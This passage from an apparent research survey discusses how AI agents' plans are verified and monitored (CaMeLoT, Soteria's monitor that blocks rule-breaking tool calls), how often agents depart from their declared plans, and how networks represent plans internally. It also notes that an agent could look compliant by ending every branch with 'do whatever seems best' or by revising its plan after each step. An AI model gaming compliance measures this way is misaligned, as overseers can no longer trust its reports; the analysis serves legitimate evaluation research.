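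A model checker, a program that tests such formulas on a finite graph, then searches for a path that violates them. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path to the language model and prompts it for a better plan. In one test, Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a plan that met seven requirements, along with seven faulty versions that each broke one requirement. The model checker rejected all seven faulty versions, including one that opened an incident ticket but never resolved it or passed it on.

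### What the graph leaves out

The graph omits the conditions that decide which branch the program takes. The plan above requests approval and isolates the computer if the alert is important, and does neither if it isn't. But the graph contains all four combinations of these two choices, including a path that isolates the computer without requesting approval. This path violates the safety formula, so CaMeLoT would reject the plan even though the program can never take it. The agent could get the plan accepted by moving everything after the first line under a single "if", but then the plan would no longer scan the attachments of unimportant alerts.

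Loops cause similar problems. The Python loop ends when there are no more attachments to scan, but in the graph, leaving the loop is a free choice, and on one path the plan never leaves it. A F done is therefore false unless we assume fairness, as we did for the agent that keeps rattling the door. Fairness doesn't help if the requirement is to scan at least one attachment, because on another path the plan skips the loop. Nikolaou and colleagues accept that their treatment of loops blocks some good plans, because it does not hide any bad ones.

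Every path the program can take is also in the graph, so anything true on all paths in the graph is true of the program. But a claim that some path exists may be true of the graph and false of the program, because that path may exist only in the graph. A linear-time logic has temporal operators but no path quantifiers, and a plan satisfies a formula only if the formula is true on every path. Nikolaou and colleagues remark that such a logic would have sufficed for their examples. The two formulas above are easy to express in it, as "always, if the plan isolates a computer, it has requested approval" and "eventually done".

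However, the paper includes an example that goes beyond linear time. A user asks an agent to check some bank transactions and to change the password if any look suspicious. CaMeLoT translates this request as

A G (the plan checks the transactions → E F (it changes the password)).

After the check, it must remain possible for the plan to change the password. No linear-time formula expresses this requirement, because it concerns a path that the plan may not take. The requirement is a poor test of whether a plan fulfills the request. A plan that changes the password only if nothing looks suspicious would pass, because the graph does not include that condition.

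CaMeLoT also treats tools as black boxes. Its formulas concern which tools the plan calls, not whether the calls work. A plan can therefore pass every check even if it has no step for handling a failure to isolate the computer.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the conditions on a plan's branches. In its example, an airline's agent may cancel a booking only within 24 hours after it was made. The plan looks up the booking, calculates its age, and then either cancels it or refuses. A program verifier works out what must be true at each point of the plan, so it would not combine the "important" branch of one "if" with the "unimportant" branch of the next. It also checks that the branch conditions cover every case, so the plan cannot get stuck.

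While the agent works, Soteria removes the branches that no longer apply. If the booking turns out to be 26 hours old, only the refusal remains. The agent can still choose a different tool, but a monitor blocks calls that break the rules. A stricter mode permits only the steps in the plan. On 207 tasks with four language models, He and colleagues report that the agents broke no rules and that their completion rates were 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best rival method. Soteria combines several features, so we cannot tell how much of this gain comes from the branches.

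A plan written in prose must be translated before it can be formally checked, and the translation can introduce errors. Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, had GPT-5 turn prose plans and their goals into input for a model checker. The checker could not process about 7% of the translations, and it gave the right verdict on 95.9% of the rest. When GPT-5 judged the plans itself, it was right 99.6% of the time. Some translations passed the check even though they did not fully reflect what the plan was meant to do. A formal proof about a mistranslated plan does little to show that the original plan is sound, so it is better for the agent to write its plan in a formal language from the start.

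### Whether the agent carries out its plan

CaMeLoT checks the program that the agent's software then runs, so the agent cannot depart from it. More often, the plan is just text in the language model's context when it chooses each action.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested how closely agents follow the plans they write. Three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) wrote plans and then worked in a standard loop called ReAct, in which the model reasons, takes one action, receives the result and repeats. The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores simulated in text), Mind2Web and WebArena (tasks on websites), and SWE-bench Verified (bugs in real software).

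A program then matched each plan's steps to the agent's actions, ignoring text that did not describe an action. It counted a plan as preserved only if every step had a match and the matches came in the planned order. The agent could take extra actions in between, and the matched actions did not have to succeed. The table gives the percentage of runs that preserved their plan, as a range across the three models.

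| Benchmark | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 21.5–27.4 | 53.3–91.7 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0–1.2 | 0 |
| Mind2Web | 28.2–44.6 | 62.4–73.3 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 | 4.2–11.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12.1–25.4 | 33.3–47.9 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 | 0–3.6 |
| WebArena | 42.2–67.9 | 65.9–84.5 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 | 5.4–32.5 |

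The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, but the lowest value in the paper's results is 12.1%, for Gemma-4 on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the figures for long plans come from few runs.

The share of plans that agents preserve should fall somewhat with length even if they don't lose track of long plans, because one missed step is enough to fail. An agent with an independent 80% chance of carrying out each step would preserve 41% of four-step plans, 26% of six-step plans and 13% of nine-step plans. DeepSeek-V4's results on Mind2Web are similar, at 39% for 4–5 steps, 31% for 6–7 and 10% for 8–10. But Gemma-4's results on ALFWorld drop from 50% for 4–5 steps to 5% for 6–7, which is too steep to be explained by a constant chance of missing each step.

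Judging whether an agent has preserved a plan is also hard. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.35. The matching program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, scoring 0.31 with one and 0.34 with the other. The percentages in the table are therefore rough, although even a generous correction would leave many plans unfulfilled.

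### What enforcing a plan achieves

Oota and colleagues also built four programs that control the order of work, each for a different type of plan. With its plan only as text, DeepSeek-V4 had a success rate of 0.48 on ALFWorld and 0.36 on SWE-bench Verified. The best of these programs raised these rates to 0.92 and 0.44. Oota and colleagues conclude that the largest gains come from how agents execute plans.

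The details only partly support this. The score of 0.92 comes from a program called Search, in which the model writes three or four different plans and tries each from the beginning. The program then has the attempts scored against a list of criteria for the task and picks the best. Three ordinary ReAct runs with the same kind of selection reached only 0.53, so extra attempts alone don't explain the result. But Search does much more than hold an agent to its plan. It also requires a world that can be reset, whereas an agent in s5 of the five-state domain cannot go back and try another plan.

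The program that takes the model through one fixed plan, step by step, is a fairer test of enforcement. It raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate only from 0.48 to 0.56 on ALFWorld and from 0.36 to 0.37 on SWE-bench Verified, where the model reached 0.38 with no plan.

The best program on SWE-bench Verified breaks the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers. DeepSeek-V4's plans for it averaged nearly 14 steps, and the agent completed only about two of them, so following the plan closely can hardly explain the higher success rate. Three of the four programs also instruct the model to treat each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and to ignore steps that don't fit the situation. They enforce the order in which the model receives the steps but don't control what it does with them.

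### Good plans, poor plans and reminders

The software around an agent can also supply the plan. SWE-agent, a program that uses language models to fix bugs, normally instructs the model to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, write a patch, and validate the patch. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. They compared eight settings:

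- the standard plan
- no plan
- the standard plan without reproduction
- the standard plan without validation
- the standard plan with added runs of the software's existing tests
- the standard plan with a final summary of the changes
- a reordered plan, with the patch before reproduction
- the standard plan, repeated to the model every five steps

Their measure of compliance is more lenient than Oota and colleagues' matching rule, because it gives partial credit. It combines three scores:

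compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that occur. Order is the largest share of planned phases that first occur in the planned order. Fidelity is the number of planned phases divided by the number of phases that are planned or occur in the run. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, so its compliance is about 0.63.

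All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. The loss was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which mostly worked in a similar way without instructions, and large for DeepSeek-R1. An incomplete plan could be worse than none. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, because it submitted faulty patches that it would otherwise have corrected. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because leaving reproduction out of the plan disrupted more than its planning: it failed to produce correctly formatted tool calls on 349 of the 497 bugs.

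Adding sensible steps to a plan did not always help. DeepSeek-V3 did worse when it had to run the existing tests first, possibly because their long output distracted it from the bug. When the plan put patching before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first anyway.

Repeating the plan every five steps improved the success rates of all four models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the original instruction loses influence as the record of the run grows. However, only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely with reminders. The other three complied about as much as before, so the reminders must have helped them in some other way, perhaps by bringing them back to the task after a digression.

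Following the plan sometimes caused the failure. Each model failed to fix some bugs with a plan but fixed them without one. Many of these differences were due to chance, but between 4 and 16 per model remained after Liu and colleagues repeated the runs. In the cases they inspected, the model had followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, written a faulty test, and then kept changing its patch without ever passing that test. Without the instruction, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch, although it may have remembered the solution from its training data. Liu and colleagues conclude that strict compliance with the plan is "neither necessary nor always beneficial".

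These results concern plans that agents are given. An agent that ignores someone else's plan may be poor at following instructions but still committed to its own decisions. Neither study includes any of the strongest models available in late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

### Telling a lapse from a response

An agent that departs from its list of steps may have failed to keep a commitment or responded sensibly to an outcome the list did not cover. Suppose an agent in s1 of the five-state domain writes "a1, then a2". If it ends up in s3, it has good reason to do a3 instead of a2. If it reaches s2 but kicks the door, it has abandoned a plan that was sure to work. Both runs replace the second step, so comparing them with the list gives them the same score.

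The contingent plan "do a1; in s2 do a2; in s3 do a3" separates these cases.

| What happens after a1 | Compared with the list | Compared with the contingent plan |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reaches s2 and uses the key (a2) | follows | follows |
| The agent reaches s2 and kicks the door (a5) | departs | departs |
| The agent reaches s3 and does a3 | departs | follows |
| The agent reaches s3 and does a4 | departs | departs |
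| Something happens that neither plan covers | departs | no verdict |

The plan for fixing bugs could also have a branch, such as "try twice to reproduce the bug, and if both tests are faulty, go straight to the patch". An agent that moved on after two faulty tests would then be following its plan, but one that never tried to reproduce the bug would not. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproduction on easy bugs, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the description of such a bug already shows where it is. If the plan required a test only when the bug's location was unclear, some of these runs would comply with it.

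A few of the plans in Oota and colleagues' study contain alternatives. One plan, for heating a tomato and throwing it away, has one path in case the tomato is in the fridge and another in case it is on the countertop. The agent looked in the fridge, went to the countertop, took the tomato and heated it. Up to this point, it acted like an agent following a contingent plan. It then kept opening and closing the microwave, and the published record ends without the agent reaching the bin.

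The matching rule is badly suited to plans with alternative paths. DeepSeek-V4's plans of this type on ALFWorld averaged about 17 steps, which suggests that the count includes every alternative. An agent that needs only one of the paths will then normally fail the test, and DeepSeek-V4 preserved none of these plans. Oota and colleagues themselves warn against comparing such plans with ordinary lists.

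The branches also need conditions. In a graph like CaMeLoT's, which omits them, an agent that isolates a computer after an unimportant alert looks the same as one that follows its plan. Soteria's plans include the conditions needed to tell the two apart. But these conditions use data that the agent collects, such as the age of a booking. A condition like "the test is faulty" is much harder for a program to check.

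An agent may also revise its remaining steps after every result, in which case comparing its actions with the latest plan can make it look more faithful to its plans than it is. One of Oota and colleagues' programs allows such revisions, and on ALFWorld the agents using it completed 100% of their planned steps but only 55–66% of the tasks. We therefore need a record of which plan the agent had at each moment and why it changed it.

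*PIVOT* (2026) describes a method for finding the first step at which an agent's actions diverge from its plan. The result just before that step can help explain the divergence. If the plan did not cover that result, the agent had to improvise, and we can check whether its next action still served the plan's goal. If the result was expected, the agent more likely strayed from the plan by mistake, although it may have noticed an error in the plan.

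Users seem to mind agents departing from a plan more than agents following it too rigidly. Of the user reports analysed in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), 763 (11.5%) concern agents that departed from an agreed plan or the expected course, and only 35 (0.5%) concern agents that failed to adapt when circumstances changed. But a user who has approved a list of steps will notice any departure from it, including one that an unexpected result made necessary.

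Branching plans would not cover every case, since nobody can list all outcomes in advance. An agent could also look compliant by ending every branch with "otherwise, do whatever seems best", because nothing it did after a surprise would then count as a departure from the plan. A compliance score for branching plans should therefore be reported with the share of the agent's actions for which the plan ruled out at least one option.

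## Plans found inside trained networks

An agent may have a plan that it never writes down. A network trained to play a game outputs only its next move, but the numbers it computes to choose that move may contain information about later moves. Researchers have found information about later steps in networks that solve box-pushing puzzles, play chess and write verse.

To judge whether a network has a contingent plan, we have to separate its options (Nau's OR branches) from the outcomes it may face (Nau's AND branches). A network that compares a1 with a6 in s1 represents two options, but representing options, however many, is not enough for a contingent plan. The network must represent at least two outcomes of a1 and a different next action for each.

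### Reading activations and changing them

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from those of the layer before. To find out what the activations contain, researchers record them in many situations and train a probe to predict something from them, such as a move that the agent made later. The usual probe is linear. For each possible answer k it has a list of weights w_k, and it gives the answer a score by multiplying the weights with the activations g and adding up the results:

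score of k = w_k · g

The probe then picks the answer with the highest score. It is too simple to work out much by itself, so accurate predictions suggest that the network has already done most of the computation. As a check, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network.

Even an accurate probe does not prove that a network plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, although the model only has to add 2 each time. A probe may also detect information that the network contains but never uses.

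To test whether a network uses the information a probe finds, researchers change the network's activations and observe its behaviour. They can steer the network by adding a vector to its activations, such as the probe's weights for a different answer. They can also set some activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with activations the network computed for a different input (activation patching). If the behaviour changes as it would under a different plan, the network was using the information.

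### A network that plans in Sokoban

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. The network runs its three layers three times before every move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for each square of the board, so information about a square is easy to locate.

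Bush and colleagues define plans as "sequences of potential future actions". They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and those plans influence how it acts.

To find plans, the researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never, and the agent's later moves determined which was correct. Probes that received only the 32 numbers for a square did far better than probes that received the raw board. When drawn on the board, the probes' answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

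Some of the evidence that the network evaluates its plans comes from changes in these routes. In one example, the decoded route first took a short way that was blocked, then switched to a longer one. In another, the network changed which target it planned to push a box to. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 games, which gave the network 15 extra runs through its layers per game. The probes' predictions of the agent's later behaviour improved over these runs. During training, the network began to benefit reliably from such pauses only once the probes could decode its plans well.

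To test whether the plans influence behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The routes were for the agent in some levels and for a box in others. They made 25 levels of each type and reflected and rotated them to get 200. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for a suitable direction to one square at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also tried random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

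| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors gave very uneven results, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the result for boxes in layer 1 is the least convincing. The other results are hard to explain unless the network uses what the probes decode. The researchers specified only part of the long route, and the network had to fill in the rest. In the examples they show, the decoded plan also changed to the long route.

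Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a separately trained network of the same design. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and they found that 59 of these channels store planned moves. For example, a high number for a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Researchers can read the plan directly from the channels, without a probe.

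The network starts short pieces of route next to boxes, targets and the agent, then extends them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that do this encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase its last few steps. Another route can then replace it. If two routes conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other. This mechanism is better evidence that the network evaluates routes than a few examples of it switching between them.

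Taufeeque and colleagues also used their description to change what the network can do. They had trained it only on 10 × 10 boards, but when they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, it could keep longer routes stable and solved a 40 × 40 level.

The network carries its plan from one move to the next. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the 59. The stored plan therefore guides later choices, which is one of the roles Bratman gave to intentions.

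Both studies found a single intended sequence of moves. The network works on routes for several boxes at once, as parts of one plan. It also keeps rival routes for the same box for a while, then narrows them down to one. Some channels store moves for later. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, one channel can hold the second push until the first is over. The plan can therefore use a square twice, but both pushes belong to the same course of events.

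Sokoban is deterministic and the agent sees the whole board, so a fixed sequence of actions is enough and the agent has no reason to form a contingent plan. The probes could not have shown a contingent plan anyway, because they make one prediction per square and researchers trained them on what the agent actually did. If the agent had planned to push a box left after one outcome and right after another, the probes would have shown only one of these pushes.

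### Looking ahead in chess

A chess player cannot control the opponent's replies, so a good player may need a different answer to each. The chess program Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network plays well even without the search. It receives a position and gives a probability for every legal move. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network represents both its next move and the move it would make after the opponent's reply.

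*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work to longer puzzles. Cruz counted both sides' moves, so the player makes moves 1, 3, 5 and 7. The network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Cruz slightly altered a position, for example by adding a pawn, so that the best move no longer worked. He then patched one square's activations from the altered position into the network's run on the original. If this lowered the probability the network gave to the correct first move, the network had been using information stored at that square.

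Patching the squares where the player's third and fifth moves would end often had this effect, but its size depended strongly on the type of position. The effect was small for the seventh move, which a probe could decode only slightly better from the trained network than from a random one. Cruz concluded that seven moves are close to the network's limit. He also identified a component that carries information from a later move's square to the first move's square.

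Probes decoded the opponent's moves accurately, although the fourth move was harder to predict than the player's own fifth. But when the opponent moved to a square that the player's moves did not use, patching that square had no significant direct effect in any type of puzzle. Cruz suggests that the network may use this information indirectly, in ways that patching one square cannot detect.

The choice of puzzles may also have contributed, since an agent that expects a single reply does not need a plan for others. For the puzzles of three and five moves, the researchers kept only those in which a weaker network gave the best reply a probability of more than 70%. They wanted there to be in effect only one sensible reply, so that the opponent's choices would not complicate the results.

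Cruz did find signs of alternative lines. From about 4 million puzzles he selected 609 in which

- the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 0.3
- after either of them, it gave one reply a probability of at least 0.7
- after that reply, it gave one third move a probability of at least 0.7.

Cruz also excluded checkmates and required the first and third moves of both lines to go to four different squares. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. We would expect this if the network compares two continuations and the patch disrupts one of them. The effects varied between types of puzzle, and the four types for which he shows results contain only 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

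The network therefore represents several branches, but they begin with the player's own options. A contingent plan would cover two possible replies by the opponent to the same first move, with a different third move for each, such as "if the king takes the knight, give check, and if it steps aside, take the rook". The puzzle selection excluded such cases because it required the network to be confident of one reply.

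Cruz acknowledges that his results cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. There is also evidence that the network can find a good line and not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that met similar conditions.

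Look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could decode the third move of the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that move's square still affected the network's output. In one position, cutting the single connection that carries information from the third move to the first reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%.

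Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. When they steered the network to respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

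Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it directed 93.1% of its visits to the correct move on average, which suggests that training on them would have rewarded the correct move over a safe one. Such positions probably never came up in training, so the network seems to have applied a habit that works in ordinary games but fails in these puzzles.

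In the forgotten puzzles, then, researchers can decode a line that the network does not follow. By our definition this line is not an intention, because it does not guide even the first move. The version of the network that Cruz studied also receives only the current position and retains nothing from earlier moves. It may find the same line again on its next turn, but unlike the Sokoban network, it has no stored commitment to that line.

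### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. To complete a rhyming couplet, it has to end the second line with a word that rhymes with the end of the first. It could choose this word early and write the line to lead up to it. Or it could write most of the line without a plan and look back at the first line only when it needs a rhyme. Researchers call this second approach improvisation.

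In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before it wrote this line, its activations already contained a component for "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed this component, the model more often ended with another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit", where the words before the rhyme also changed. Lindsey and colleagues had only a few examples, and nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the experiment because the model's weights are not public.

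Four studies published in 2026 tested open models. Two of them, by Hanna and Ameisen and by Maar and colleagues, distinguish forward from backward planning. In forward planning, an early representation causes a later word. In backward planning, it also influences the words in between so that they lead up to that word. A model that improvises can still be sensitive to the rhyme, so evidence that it will rhyme is not enough to show that it plans.

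### Whether the line break matters

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In larger models, these probes did much better than probes at the words that followed. In ordinary prose, probes predicting a word eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequency.

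This result looks like planning, but Ma and Rui also give another explanation, "passive attention accumulation". Each position in a language model can collect information from earlier positions. If the line break collects information from the word before it, a probe at the line break will find the rhyme even if the model never reads it from that position.

Patching can distinguish between these explanations. For example, Ma and Rui gave a model a first line ending in "fright", replaced some of its activations with those from a line ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". If the model uses information stored at the line break, patching that position should change the rhyme. If it keeps attending to the last word of the first line, only patching that word should change the rhyme. The table gives the percentage of completions with the new rhyme when they patched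 all layers at once, for the largest model of each family and the second-largest Gemma-3 model.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. In that model, patching the last word had a strong effect in early layers, but this effect was lost around layer 30, where patching the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, components that copy information between positions. The other models kept relying on the last word, although probes could find the rhyme at the line break in the larger ones. The study used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is very large.

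The Gemma-3-27B result shows that the model moves the rhyme to a new position before it starts the second line. The test measured the rhyme at the end of the line, so it does not by itself show that the model chose the earlier words to lead up to that rhyme.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked in much smaller open models for the kind of rhyme plan found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In seven set-ups with 444 pairs and 8,640 composed lines, interventions at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. They strongly affected the next word, but this effect faded before the end of the line. The paper gives three possible explanations: the models are too small, the tools cannot detect the plan, or the models choose the rhyme only when they write it. Its data fit the first explanation but cannot test it.

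### Whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations for first lines ending in one rhyme and subtracted the average for lines ending in another. They added 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single position, usually the last word of the first line. With this change, the models produced the new rhyme almost as reliably as they normally produced the original one, except for the models that were worst at rhyming.

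Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether these earlier words prepare for the ending, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, so the model had to supply a new last word without access to the original rhyme. All the models still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and they did about as well at producing the new rhyme from lines written under steering.

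This test rules out the simplest form of improvisation, in which the rhyme plays no part until the last word, but it doesn't show why the earlier words suit the rhyme. The average activations for lines ending in words like "light" and "night" may carry some of these words' meaning as well as their sound. Steering with them could then produce a line about the evening, which would make "night" more likely even if the model had not planned for a rhyme. The same could happen without steering, because the first line also sets the subject of the second.

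Hanna and Ameisen used a stricter test on five Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They broke the activations down into features, most of which represent a single concept or sound. In tests on couplets, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new one. This often changed the rhyme in the larger models, which shows forward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from both the new line and the original line, and had the model supply it while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the new line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there than in the original line. It did equally well with both, so they concluded that there was little backward planning. Their analysis of the features suggests that these models do little planning at the start of the second line, and that near its end they detect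 that a rhyme is due and use the first line to find the sound.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Maar and colleagues' test can detect a slight preference for words that suit the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen's test detects such a preference only if it helps a model that is already being steered to the rhyme, so the test may miss small effects. On both accounts, models up to this size do not plan a whole line in detail. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may plan further ahead, since the signs of planning mostly increase with size.

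### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The best evidence against the improvisation explanation comes from simpler sentences. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the beginning "Someone who handles financial records is". The word "accountant" does not appear in this text, so a model cannot look back at it, but it needs to anticipate the word to choose "an" instead of "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a".

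Features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. When Hanna and Ameisen switched such features off, "an" became less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", making the features five times as strong raised the probability of "an". Neither change had much effect in sentences that required "a", which the models tend to choose by default.

There are two objections to calling this planning. First, the feature for "accountant" might raise the probability of "an" directly, because the two often occur together. But when the researchers changed this feature while holding all the others fixed, the effects became much weaker, so most of the influence goes through other features, such as those for choosing an article. Second, the models may treat "an accountant" as one long word. But this is a less plausible explanation of how they choose between "is" and "are" to match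 the number that comes next, as in "there is 1 dog left".

Maar and colleagues found the same behaviour with their own method. When they steered 23 models towards an answer that begins with a consonant, all of them used "a" more often and "an" less often. These tests are good evidence of both forward and backward planning, but usually over only one or two words.

In all four studies, researchers looked for one rhyme or one answer at a time, so they could find at most one intended end. The "rabbit" and "habit" example suggests that a model may have more than one candidate, but both words are the model's own options. *Before the Choice* (Ustaomeroglu et al., 2026) reports that, in several tasks, language models' activations contained information about correct continuations that the models did not use. It warns that this information could have several sources. The model may have worked out where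 each path leads, or it may only represent how the parts of the task are connected. The decoder that researchers train to read the activations may also have learned to reconstruct the paths itself.

A language model faces some uncertainty, because its software usually picks each word at random according to the probabilities the model gives. Maar and colleagues generated 50 second lines for each first line, and the better models reached the rhyme in most of them, with different words leading up to it. These models resemble Clara, who pursues the same end whether or not Ben arrives. But a model can do this by choosing each word based on the words already there, without having prepared a continuation for every word it might have written.

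### Tests with uncertain outcomes

None of these experiments gave a network an action with several possible results and checked whether it had prepared a response to each. In an appendix, Bush and colleagues looked at a network trained on Mini PacMan, a maze game in which the agent eats food while ghosts chase it. The game is a limited test of uncertainty because the ghosts' moves largely depend on the agent's. They follow it using a standard search method, and chance mainly determines the maze and the number of ghosts.

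Bush and colleagues found little sign that the Mini PacMan network repres.ed its route for the rest of the game, unlike the Sokoban network. But they could decode which squares it would visit in the next 16 steps. In examples, it seemed to develop several routes at once and to change large parts of them. The shorter horizon may reflect the difficulty of predicting distant events in this game, or just the length of some games. The researchers call these results "very preliminary". They did not steer this network or test whether its routes were responses to different moves by the ghosts. The experiment therefore suggests that the network represents several routes, but not that those routes depend on what the ghosts do.

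They also gave the Sokoban network levels in which walls appear and disappear, and showed examples in which it still forms plans. An agent can cope with a new wall by planning again, as the woman with the broken light bulb does, so these examples do not show that the network had prepared for the wall.

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) deals with uncertain outcomes directly, but in a planner designed to handle them. The planner uses a network trained to predict the results of actions. Designers usually train such networks to minimise squared error, which is lowest when they predict the average of the possible results. If an action moves a robot either 0 or 10 metres with equal probability, the network learns to predict 5 metres, which never happens. Similarly, a plan to cross ice can look safe because the network averages a successful crossing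 with a fall.

The paper's planner, CoLaP, samples several possible futures for each plan instead of predicting one average future. It estimates how long reaching the goal from each would take, so a state that looks close to the goal but that the agent cannot recover from counts as far away. On nine tasks with irreversible outcomes, CoLaP had the highest average success rate of the methods compared. But its designers built in the step that separates the outcomes, so its success does not show that a network would learn to separate them through training alone.

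## Recovering a branching plan from a learned policy

We can describe a trained network's behaviour as a plan even if nothing inside the network resembles one. Given a model of the environment, any policy induces a strategy. At each moment in the tree, we keep the actions that the policy might take there and discard the rest. If π gives the probability of each action, and θ is a threshold, the rule for a moment m is

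allowed actions at m = every action a with π(a | what the agent has observed up to m) > θ.

The strategy then consists of the choice cells of the allowed actions. A deterministic policy leaves one cell at each moment, while a stochastic policy can leave several, in which case the plan keeps some options open.

A network's output depends only on what it observes, so it gives the same probabilities at any two moments it cannot tell apart. The induced strategy is therefore uniform as long as θ is fixed. This means we cannot attribute the plan "enter the right code" to a network that faces the safe without knowing the code.

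### Which actions count

Suppose that in s2 a network uses the key (a2) with probability 0.97 and kicks the door (a5) with probability 0.03. Its plan is strong if we ignore actions with probability below 5%, but only weak if we count every possible action, because a kick may lead to s5. If a kick works half the time, the network succeeds with probability 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.985. The probability that it succeeds in all of 50 independent trials is 0.985⁵⁰, or about 47%. The probability that it kicks the door at least once in those trials is 78%.

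Setting θ = 0 doesn't work for most networks, because they turn scores into probabilities with softmax, which gives every available action a probability above zero. All such networks would then have the same plan, which permits everything.

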